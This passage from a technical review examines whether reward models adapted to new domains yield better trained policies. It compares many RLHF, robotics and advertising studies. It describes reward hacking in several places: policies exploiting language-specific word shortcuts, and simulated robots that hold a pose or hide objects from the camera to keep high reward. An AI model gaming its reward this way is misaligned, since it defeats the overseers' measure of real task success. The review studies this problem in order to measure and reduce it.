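ANCHOR has the best net transfer score of the three students, although its accuracy on target pairs is 11 points lower than SEAM's. The score's penalty for source losses makes sense if the reward model must keep working on the source. The hospital will never use its reward model on news, so it would want only the target accuracy.

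ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the large model from before training. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the student's internal representation of a reply and the frozen copy's. The idea is that the original representations are useful for judging many kinds of text, and that training on one dataset shifts them towards that dataset's quirks.

ANCHOR's results are mixed. It is best or tied for best in 41 of the 60 comparisons that Le and colleagues make with these scores. By the published accuracies, it beats plain training on the target in 17 of 24 transfers, with an average gain of 0.9 points and individual results from 2.6 points worse to 6.7 points better. The largest gain comes from a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the source dataset that Le and colleagues also used to choose the strength of the penalty. Most of the remaining loss is not due to the teacher's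 weak labels, since even students trained on real source labels score an average of 5.2 points below students trained on target labels.

Le and colleagues also moved closer to a policy test by having their reward models choose the best of four ready-made replies to each prompt in UltraFeedback, whose labels derive from GPT-4's evaluations. With HelpSteer3 as the source, ANCHOR found the top reply 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for plain training. With Anthropic Helpful as the source, the figures were 45.2% and 44.2%. Accuracy on pairs also rose, by 2.6 and 0.4 points respectively. The two measures are likely to move together, because both count correct rankings of existing replies. The top-reply figures also don't show how bad the wrong picks were.

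A policy test would be more informative, and one of Le and colleagues' cases is well suited to it. On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama student from HelpSteer3 reaches 54.4% accuracy with plain training and 61.2% with ANCHOR, while a model trained on that dataset's own labels reaches 72.6%. Under independent noise, policies trained on these three models would keep 14%, 34% and 65% of the possible gain. Differences that large should be visible after a few training runs. If the policies turned out alike, ANCHOR's extra accuracy would concern comparisons that don't matter to the policy. The test would also check, as accuracy can't, whether ANCHOR helps with the unusual replies that a trained policy writes. It may do little for them, because its penalty applies only to replies in the source data. Le and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

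### Policies trained on another language's reward model

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained policies on reward models transferred across languages without adaptation. The reward models learned from human ratings of summaries in one of six languages, such as German or Turkish, and then scored summaries in another. They could read both languages because they started from a multilingual base model. Wu and colleagues did the same for chat replies in English, Spanish and Russian.

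The summarization experiments used both best-of-n sampling and PPO, while the chat experiments used only best-of-n because reinforcement learning didn't work on that dataset. Each judge compared the resulting policy's output with the starting policy's, so a win rate of 50% meant no improvement. Human raters preferred the new output more than 70% of the time in the best cases. With the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, best-of-n summaries had an average win rate of 58.8% over all 30 pairs of different languages. A reward model trained on machine-translated ratings did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

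In each of the evaluations, by PaLM 2, GPT-4 and human raters, a reward model trained on another language's ratings sometimes produced a better policy than one trained on the target language's own ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up shortcuts specific to its language. If highly rated Spanish summaries happen to contain certain words, a reward model trained on them may reward those words, and a Spanish policy can easily write more of them. A reward model trained on German ratings has shortcuts too, but they involve German words that a Spanish policy rarely writes.

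The paper gives three pieces of evidence. First, the foreign reward models won much less often when the judge was a reward model trained on the target language's ratings, as one would expect if the judge had the same shortcuts. But such a judge might favour its own language's reward model for better reasons too. Second, word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in reward models' scores on their own language and 63% on another, a very small difference. Third, the weaker result from translated ratings also fits, although poor translation could explain it.

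This result matters for adaptation because a reward model trained on target labels is normally what other methods try to match. Wu and colleagues conclude that a reward model must generalise to the new language for the policy to improve, but that neither this ability, nor similarity between the languages, nor KL divergence from the starting policy fully explains which policies do well. For the hospital, the risk is that fine-tuning on the doctors' labels teaches the reward model to reward stock clinical phrases. A policy trained on that model could add these phrases to every summary, whereas one trained on the editors' reward model would not be rewarded for doing so.

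The results also depended on the starting policy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the target language's example summaries with machine translations, both the starting policy and the best-of-n results got worse. PPO, which can move further from a poor starting policy, lost little apart from a few runs that failed.

### Adapting to the policy's own drift

Training itself moves the policy's outputs away from the labelled data, so some researchers treat the current outputs as the target domain and keep adapting the reward model to them.

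In their only policy test, Wu and Choudhury used 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each epoch of PPO, they ran domain-invariant training on the reward model, using the policy's replies as the unlabelled target. The true reward was whether the policy answered or refused correctly, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Over 20 epochs and three seeds, the policy with the adapted reward model improved faster than the one with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They present these results only as curves and don't report the reward model's accuracy in this test, so it can't be compared with the accuracy gains on their four other shifts.

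*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reweights old labels towards the current policy, has much fuller policy results. The argument for reweighting assumes a reward model that is too simple to be accurate everywhere. Such a model fits best where it has the most data, which is on the starting policy's outputs, and even unlimited labels of the same kind would not remove its errors elsewhere. Reweighting shifts the fit towards the current policy's outputs.

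The study measures reward model accuracy only in a toy task, where a policy chooses a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. With ordinary PPO, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own choices fell during training, while the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible. In this task, accuracy on the policy's own outputs and the policy's performance moved together.

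For language models, the researchers took labels from Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the true reward. The policy and reward model had the same lineage, in line with the RewardBench 2 results. The table gives the share of cases in which Skywork-Reward scored the policy's output higher than a reference text.

| Policy and task | PPO or GRPO, fixed reward model | Corrected, 2 rounds | Corrected, 3 rounds |
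|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Pythia 6.9B was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each output with the average of a group of outputs instead of training a value network. The first row is an average of three seeds, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Refitting the reward model adds about a fifth to the training time.

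However, much of the gain comes from a change to the KL penalty rather than from reweighting. The penalty normally keeps the policy near its starting point. In each new round, the method instead keeps the policy near where the last round ended, so it can move further from its starting point. In a single-seed comparison, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the moving penalty 67.5%, and the full method with three rounds 71.7%. The moving penalty alone thus provided about two thirds of the improvement.

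The weights were also nearly equal. If the new policy is a thousand times more likely than the old one to write each reply in a pair, the exact weight for that pair is a million, and a few such pairs would outweigh all the others. The study's error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, so with weights up to 10 the company would need 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee. The researchers therefore limited each weight to 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. After that, no pair counts more than 1.002 times as much as an unweighted pair, and a pair that the new policy is 10^43 times less likely to write still has a weight of 0.91.

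Making the weights less equal didn't help. With powers from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate after two rounds varied between 70.0% and 74.4% without a trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The published ablations include no reward model retrained without weights, so some of the gain could come from switching partway to a newly trained reward model whose random errors differ from the old one's.

The same study tested a pseudo-label method called RLP-SPG. It samples ten replies to each prompt from the current policy and groups those that say the same thing. If one group has at least four replies, the method marks a reply from the largest group as better than a reply from another group, and retrains the reward model on these pairs. The resulting policies were worse than PPO's in three of the four settings. On Reddit summaries, for example, Pythia 1B scored 57.1%, compared with 62.9% under PPO, and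 Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 72.8%, compared with 80.5%. The researchers wrote their own version of the method because they found no public code. One likely weakness of the method is that it treats the policy's most common answer as correct. If most of the policy's summaries of a patient's record omit the allergies, the method will teach the reward model to prefer the omission.

### Pseudo-labels and the starting policy

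*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* evaluates policies instead of reward models. Its domain shifts include going from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and from a Reddit forum on engineering to one on cooking. In the adapted version, a larger teacher model writes a reply to each prompt from the target domain, and a pseudo-label marks that reply as better than the one already in the dataset. The policy first learns to imitate the teacher's replies, then trains against a reward model fitted to the pseudo-labels. In the unadapted version, both stages use only data from the source domain.

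The judge, GPT-5 nano, compares the policy's output with a human-written reference. On the question-answering task, it agreed with human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The table gives win rates on the target before and after reinforcement learning. A few of these were calculated by subtracting the published gap between source and target from the published source score.

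| Policy, target task | Optimiser | Source labels: before → after | Pseudo-labels: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news summaries | GRPO | 36.1% → 58.8% | 83.4% → 80.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, news summaries | GRPO | 39.0% → 42.8% | 70.5% → 68.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, news summaries | PPO | 39.0% → 41.7% | 70.5% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, cooking answers | GRPO | 64.4% → 58.3% | 66.7% → 65.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, cooking answers | PPO | 64.4% → 58.2% | 66.7% → 68.5% |

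In four of the five cases, the policy got worse when it was trained against the pseudo-labelled reward model after imitating the teacher. On news summaries, the Llama policy's win rate fell slightly, from 83.4% after imitation to 80.2% after training against the reward model. Someone who compared only the final policies would miss this drop and conclude that the reward model worked very well, because the policy trained on source labels won 58.8% of the time.

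A likely reason is that the reward model learned to distinguish the teacher's replies from the dataset's. Once the policy writes like the teacher, this helps little in choosing between two of the policy's replies. The judge may also have inflated the gain from imitation, since it is a language model and may be biased toward another language model's style.

The unadapted reward models had mixed effects. The one trained on preferences between Reddit summaries raised Llama's win rate on news by 23 points, so preferences between summaries can transfer well without adaptation. The one trained on engineering answers lowered the win rate on cooking answers by 6 points, even though the two forums have the same format.

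Pseudo-labels had another drawback that win rates don't measure. The policies trained on them suffered mode collapse, so their outputs for the same prompt became very similar. This might not matter to a hospital that needs one good summary of each note, but best-of-n sampling has little to choose from when all 16 summaries are nearly the same.

### What the two kinds of gain look like together

| Study | Shift | Change in accuracy on target labels | Change in policy outcome | Optimiser | Judge of the policy |
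|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Choudhury | Language, formality, few labels | +4.0, +3.2 and +7.5 points | No policy trained | – | – |
| Wu and Choudhury | Policy's own drift | Not reported | Faster improvement, better on held-out prompts | PPO, 20 epochs | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Le and colleagues | Between preference datasets | +0.9 points on average | No policy trained; picks the top reply 1.1 to 3.7 points more often | Best-of-4 among ready-made replies | Dataset's labels |
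| Wu and colleagues | Between languages, no adaptation | Needed for a good policy, but not enough to explain it | 58.8% average win rate over the starting policy | Best-of-n | PaLM 2 |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Policy's own drift | Measured only in a toy task | 62.9% → 73.6% | PPO, 300,000 samples | The model that labelled the training pairs |
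| *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* | Reddit to news summaries | – | 58.8% → 80.2%, mostly from imitation | GRPO | GPT-5 nano |

The largest accuracy gains and the largest policy gains come from different experiments, each of which reports only one of the two measures. Combining them would not show that a few points of accuracy produce ten or twenty points of win rate, because the policy gains come partly from other changes, such as a looser KL penalty or a better starting policy. Training every policy from the same start with the same settings, as in the protocol described earlier, would separate these effects.

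### Do the gains survive more pressure?

Of these five studies, the one on off-policy correction gives the clearest evidence on optimisation pressure. It trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries for up to five rounds, with one seed, and compared it with PPO on a fixed reward model, which reached 59.7%.

| Rounds | Win rate | Lead over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 71.7% | 12.0 points |
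| 4 | 74.4% | 14.7 points |
| 5 | 74.9% | 15.2 points |

In this study the lead grew and then levelled off, without shrinking or reversing. The researchers also varied the strength of PPO's KL penalty. PPO did better with a weaker penalty than the default, so part of the lead in the table comes from leaving that penalty untuned. PPO didn't match the corrected method at any setting, even though the researchers hadn't tuned that method either.

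This test is easier to pass than one judged by doctors, because the Skywork model that judges the answers also labelled the training pairs, so it shares any mistakes it taught the reward model. Repeating the comparison with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge gave a similar lead, 70.4% to 57.0%, but has the same weakness.

The researchers also tested direct preference optimisation and a version of it that gives more weight to replies the current policy is likely to write. Both got worse when training continued past 100,000 samples. The researchers think overfitting to the training prompts may be the cause.

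The other four studies don't measure how an adaptation gain changes as optimization pressure rises, so they aren't evidence for or against a reversal. Wu and Choudhury's curves come closest, but they cover only 20 epochs at one KL setting and don't show what would happen under stronger optimization. The fall in win rates after training on pseudo-labels is measured against the policy's own starting point, so it doesn't show how adapted and unadapted reward models compare as pressure grows. In the earlier invented example, the better-adapted model wins at n = 4 and loses at n = 64, but none of these studies tests whether the curves cross this way with real labels from a new domain.

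## Adapted rewards in control tasks and field tests

In the hospital case, doctors have to read each new policy's summaries to find out whether training helped. Control tasks are easier to evaluate because a simulator records the return, or an observer can see whether a robot stacked the block. Several groups have therefore trained many policies on learned rewards, and some report the policy's success alongside a score for the reward model.

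### Rewards known in some conditions, policies needed in others

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) gave an early formal definition of this problem. An agent can practise in a few environments where it receives the true reward and in a wider set where it doesn't, and the aim is a policy that does well across all of them. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the shift is milder than a move from news to medicine.

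The simplest approach fits a reward model to the known rewards and trains a policy on it in the unlabelled environments. Finn and colleagues proposed an alternative, S3G, which first trains a policy where the reward is known and keeps its runs as demonstrations. In the unlabelled environments, S3G then alternates between adjusting a learned reward so that the demonstrations score higher than the current policy's runs, and training the policy on the adjusted reward.

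The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks, over a range of conditions that includes both sets.

| Task, and what changes | No adaptation | Fitted reward model | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around a wall (higher wall) | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach with a two-joint arm (heavier arm) | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump a wall with a cheetah-like robot (higher wall) | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

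On the first two tasks, training on the fitted reward model gave a worse policy than no adaptation. Much of the difficulty in the task with the 29% result comes from learning from that kind of reward, since the policy trained on the true reward reached only 36% on the same task. Finn and colleagues suggest that S3G's rewards are better shaped, meaning that they give more guidance during the task. The trial counts also favoured S3G. On the arm task, it used 900 trials in the unlabelled environments, while the policy trained on the true reward had 300. On the steering task, the counts were 300 and 250.

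In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) showed how policies exploit a reward model in situations that its labels don't cover. Their reward models scored camera images. A simulated walker learned to hold a walking pose without moving. A robot arm dropped the object it was meant to lift but kept its high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. Another arm, meant to stack blocks, hid them all from the camera.

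Xu and Denil's remedy is a second network that estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given situation, and the policy gets no reward where the network judges it unreliable. The labelled situations serve as examples of reliable ones. Part of the policy's own experience resembles the labelled data, so Xu and Denil treat that experience as a mixture in which a share η is reliable, rather than as entirely unreliable. They can then find the network's error on the unreliable part by subtraction. Suppose η is 0.5 and the network approves 90% of the labelled situations and 55% of the policy's. The reliable half should account for 0.5 × 90% = 45 points of that 55%. The other 10 points come from the unreliable half, so the network wrongly approves 10 / 0.5 = 20% of that half.

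In the lifting task, policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest score from several reward models worked less well. On the walker it helped at first, but the policy then deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached. Xu and Denil also tested a small change of conditions by giving the other objects on the tray different shapes during policy training than during labelling. Their method kept nearly all its performance.

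The method depends on η, chosen by search. In the lifting task, the η with the smallest reward errors also gave the best policy, but those errors were measured on the policy's own episodes, where the simulator supplied the true reward. A team without a simulator would need another way to choose η.

### When an imperfect reward is good enough

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) asked how good a reward model has to be for offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a log of past runs and never tries anything new. They had about 8,000 logged runs of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks, such as putting an object in a box, but labels for only a few runs.

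They tried two kinds of label. The first marked between 181 and 371 runs as successful but didn't give the step at which each succeeded. Their method labels every step of a successful run as a failure until a fixed time and as a success afterwards, and labels every step of the unlabelled runs as a failure. Some of these labels are wrong, so the method then splits the runs into two halves, trains a model on each half and uses each model to relabel the other half. It can repeat this several times. Because no model relabels its own training data, it can't just reproduce labels it has memorised.

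The second kind of label marked every step, but only for 16 to 47 successful runs. With these labels, the best method also treated all unlabelled runs as failures. Giving it eight times as many labelled runs made little difference.

Both approaches produced policies that scored close to those trained on the true reward, although not in every task. Policies trained to copy the successful runs directly reached only a third to two thirds of the true-reward score.

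Accuracy was not useful for grading these reward models because successful steps are rare. If one run in ten succeeds at step 200 and ends 20 steps later, while the other nine fail and run for 400 steps, a model that always predicts failure is right on 99.5% of steps. Konyushkova and colleagues instead used measures such as precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, on 59 to 101 extra runs that they labelled for each task.

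These scores correlated positively but fairly weakly with the policy's final return. Reward models with very high scores reliably produced good policies, but in the insertion task some with poor scores also trained useful ones. Repeated relabelling narrowed the spread of policy returns between reward models with different settings and hardly changed the best return, so choosing the right model mattered less.

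Whether an imperfect reward was good enough depended on the optimiser. The main algorithm, critic-regularised regression (CRR), copies actions from the log and gives more weight to those that a value network scores highly. D4PG instead optimises for whatever actions the value network scores highest. With one of the learned rewards, CRR's results on all four tasks were close to those it achieved with the true reward, while D4PG failed completely. D4PG was capable of learning two of the tasks, since it had done reasonably well on them with the true reward.

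Konyushkova and colleagues think that CRR tolerates reward errors because it mostly imitates. If so, CRR is a control-task counterpart of a tight KL limit. The evidence comes from one learned reward and two algorithms, and the labels and the policy's training data came from the same log, so it doesn't show how well CRR would tolerate reward errors in new conditions.

### Rewards that fail a newly trained policy

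The AIRL rewards in the maze worked for the policies trained alongside them but not for new ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. In their set-up, a policy called the sampler produces short stretches of movement, and a simulated judge compares pairs of them. The reward model learns from these comparisons, and the sampler trains on the reward model. After many rounds, they freeze the reward model and train a new policy on it from a random start. They then score both the sampler and the new policy with the true reward.

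The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that earns reward for speed and loses some for effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. Only the sampler's training time between rounds varied, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models and five new policies on each.

With longer training, the policies trained alongside the reward models (the samplers) improved, but new policies trained on those reward models got worse. A team that judged the reward models by their samplers would therefore have preferred the ones that were worst for training new policies. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the comparisons caused this. After 8 million steps, nearly all of the compared movements were good, so the reward model learned little about how to get from bad movement to good, which is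 what a new policy needs first. The 1-million-step data covered the range more evenly. In a small grid world, longer training did not have this effect.

In that grid world, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps, but the new policies got no worse. This is consistent with the EPIC theorem, which gives only an upper limit on regret.

A second grid world has an inside room, where the agent earns reward, and an outside room, which the sampler seldom visits. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The failures arose because the reward model had little data on the outside room and sometimes gave squares there very high scores by accident. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, each trained on a resampled set of comparisons, every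 new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well with one model or five, so their results would not have revealed the difference.

As with the language-model ensembles, averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes one that models trained on the same data could easily share. A reward model fitted to the true reward on an expert's transitions in a simple grid world matched it closely there, but maps of which parts of the image affected the model's output suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the grid world, that rule would reward the agent for going to an object that destroys the goal, although the true reward for doing so is zero. Held-out transitions from the original grid world could not have revealed this error.

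### The return lost by choosing on accuracy

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measured how much worse policies get when reward models are chosen by accuracy. They trained policies with PPO on three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each, and generated preference labels from the true reward. They selected settings in two ways, by the highest policy return and by the reward model's highest held-out accuracy.

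Hong and colleagues analyzed the standard Bradley-Terry loss and a new loss that gives each pair its own scale, τ. In the standard loss, the ideal gap between two scores is the log odds of the preference, about 0.41 if judges prefer one side 60% of the time and 2.2 if they do so 90% of the time. In their analysis, the new loss multiplies that gap by τ, which goes to its lower limit for close calls and to its upper limit for clear ones. With limits of 0.1 and 5, the two gaps could become 0.04 and 11. Neither change affects the order of the scores, so accuracy would stay the same.

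The table gives each return with the reward model's accuracy in brackets.

| Robot and loss | Chosen by return | Chosen by accuracy | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, standard | 2,724 (89.1%) | 2,621 (89.4%) | 4% |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive | 2,875 (89.5%) | 2,865 (90.8%) | 0.4% |
| Ant, standard | 2,918 (85.6%) | 2,751 (87.9%) | 6% |
| Ant, adaptive | 3,177 (85.5%) | 3,009 (89.2%) | 5% |
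| Hopper, standard | 1,325 (92.1%) | 745 (93.2%) | 44% |
| Hopper, adaptive | 1,692 (91.4%) | 1,135 (93.3%) | 33% |

In the worst case, a reward model that was 1.1 points more accurate produced a policy that earned 44% less. On the other two robots, choosing the reward model by accuracy lowered return by at most 6%. Hong and colleagues say their loss makes accuracy and policy results agree better, but the table supports this mainly for HalfCheetah. On Ant, choosing by accuracy lowered return by about 167 points with either loss, and on Hopper it lowered return by 557 points with one loss and 580 with the other. The adaptive loss gave better policies under either selection rule.

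The comparison favors choosing by return, because the highest of many noisy returns is partly luck. The two rules also select different PPO settings, not just different reward models, so the reward model may not account for the whole loss in return. The accuracies are also hard to compare, because each reward model's test pairs came from the policy trained with it, and a poor policy may produce pairs that are easier to rank. For the standard loss on Ant, another table in the paper reports the same return, 2,918, but an accuracy of 90.1% instead of 85.6%. That gap is larger than any accuracy difference between the two rules.

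### Robot reward models in unseen scenes

Recent robot reward models are often vision-language models that take a video of an attempt and score the robot's progress on a written instruction. Some groups that build them test the scores on labelled videos and then use the model to train a robot.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of held-out accuracy. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to rate simulated attempts from 1 to 5, then measured its mean absolute error (the average number of levels by which its ratings were off) on held-out attempts. They then trained policies to convergence using rewards from the original model and from copies saved at different stages of fine-tuning. Over three tasks, the correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

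This is the easiest setting for held-out accuracy to predict policy quality, because all the reward models were versions of one model, from untrained to fully trained, and the held-out attempts came from the same three tasks as the policies. Correlations were also high for the language reward models that differed only in label noise, because their quality again varied widely and for a single reason.

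In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model to predict success or failure and others to predict progress. Policies learned much more slowly from the learned success reward, although the true success reward worked well. A score on one type of label would miss this difference.

Lee and colleagues then trained two general reward models on 45,000 scored episodes from many kinds of robot. The models ranked first and fourth out of 22 on a benchmark of 2,831 episodes. They used the larger model to train a policy on a real robot. It gave better results than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, but worse results than rewards from a person. This real-robot test compared only two of the 22 models in the benchmark.

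In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Most earlier models learned from successful demonstrations, in which progress can simply be labeled as rising from 0 to 1 over the video. A policy in training fails often, so its reward model has to score failures accurately. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to compare pairs of attempts, and created extra failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

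*Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes FLORA, which learns a reward from a few demonstrations. On eight simulated tasks, the methods whose rewards followed progress and ranked attempts better also trained policies faster. The researchers then reused the reward models after moving or swapping the object or changing the camera angle. The rival reward models failed badly because the images looked different, while FLORA's policies still had high success rates.

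*RoboScape-R* (2025) plotted four rewards along a successful attempt in a new scene. Two behaved well: a rule based on the simulator's physical state, and a reward from a world model, a network trained to predict how scenes change. However, only the policy trained with the world model succeeded in that scene. The rule-based policy sometimes failed to lower the gripper and place the object. Because the rule used the simulator's own state, it was very unlikely to be wrong about the scene, so the fault was probably in how the policy learned from it. A curve from one successful attempt also doesn't show how a reward scores the many kinds of failed attempt.

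| Study | What was new to the reward model | Score for the reward model | Policy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Nothing (simulated tasks) | Error on held-out ratings | Correlation of 0.83 with accuracy |
| Liang and colleagues | Six scenes at three institutions, for the score | Rank correlation 14% better than rivals'; 32% better at telling successes from weaker attempts | Success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times the best rival's |
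| *Beyond Pixels* | Object position, camera angle, object | Higher progress and ranking scores than rivals on the unchanged tasks | 96% on simple unchanged tasks, 42% on hard ones; high success after each change |
| *RoboScape-R* | Scene | Rule and world model both score a success correctly | Only the world model's policy succeeds |

In Liang and colleagues' results, modest differences in ranking went with large differences in policy success. Small improvements in a reward model may matter a great deal, or the ranking scores may leave out what matters most. Ratios also don't show absolute success rates, since 2.4 times the rival's rate could be 24% against 10% or 96% against 40%.

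Tests on real robots are also small. *RynnValue* (2026) tested a reward model on tasks, objects and scenes absent from its training data, with 20 trials per policy on each task. When success rates are near 50%, two policies have to differ by about 30 percentage points before 20 trials each can reliably separate them. The reward also included a success label that a person supplied for each attempt, because the model's predictions could be noisy. That is sensible engineering, but it means the policy's success isn't due to the reward model alone.

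### A live test in advertising

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation* (Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) includes results from a live test at Meta. Before showing users anything from a new ranking model, Meta wants to know whether the model would choose ads that people click more often. It has click records only for ads that its current model chose, so those ads are the source domain and each candidate model's ads are an unlabeled target domain.

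A simulator sends the same past requests to every candidate model and records the ads each would have shown. A reward model then predicts the clicks on those ads. A candidate's estimated lift is the average prediction for its ads minus the average for the current model's ads.

Radwan and colleagues worked out which errors in the reward model distort this estimate. Let w be how much more likely the candidate is to show an ad than the current model. Then

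true lift − estimated lift = average over current ads of (w − 1) × (true reward − predicted reward)

An ad that the candidate and current models show equally often has w = 1, and any error on it cancels out. An ad that the candidate shows three times as often as the current model has w = 3, so an error on it counts twice. The training loss for the reward model therefore weights each record by |w − 1|, summed over all the candidates. A second term gives extra weight to ads that some candidates show more often than others. Ordinary importance weighting uses w instead, which puts weight on ads where errors don't affect the comparison. Neither method can help with ads that the current model never shows.

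To grade the reward model, they define recovery as the estimated lift divided by the lift measured in a live test, so a perfect estimate gives 1. Their main measure, Recovery CV, is the average absolute deviation of the candidates' recoveries from their mean, divided by that mean. Lower is better. Suppose three candidates have true lifts of 1, 2 and 4. If a reward model estimates 0.5, 1 and 2, every recovery is 0.5 and the CV is 0. If another estimates 1.2, 1.6 and 4.4, the recoveries are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, and the CV is 0.15. The first model scores better even though it halves every lift, because the goal is to rank the candidates, and scaling every lift by the same factor doesn't change their order.

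The measure has two weaknesses. First, if a model estimated −1, −2 and −4, every recovery would be −1 and the CV would again be 0, even though the ranking is reversed, so evaluators also have to check the average recovery. Second, when a candidate's true lift is close to zero, a small error produces a very large recovery.

The live evidence comes from one completed A/B test, in which Meta showed users ads from seven candidates and measured each candidate's lift over the existing model. Weighting the reward model's training data improved Recovery CV by 17.6% compared with the same approach without weights, which would lower a CV of 0.50 to 0.41, for example. The improvement could be partly chance, since it is based on seven candidates from one test.

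This is the only test here that compares an adapted reward model's predictions with measurements from real users. However, it judged existing candidates, none of which had been trained against the reward model. They could not have learned to exploit its faults, as a summariser trained with PPO could, so the 17.6% does not indicate how reliable the weighted model would be if a policy were optimised against it.
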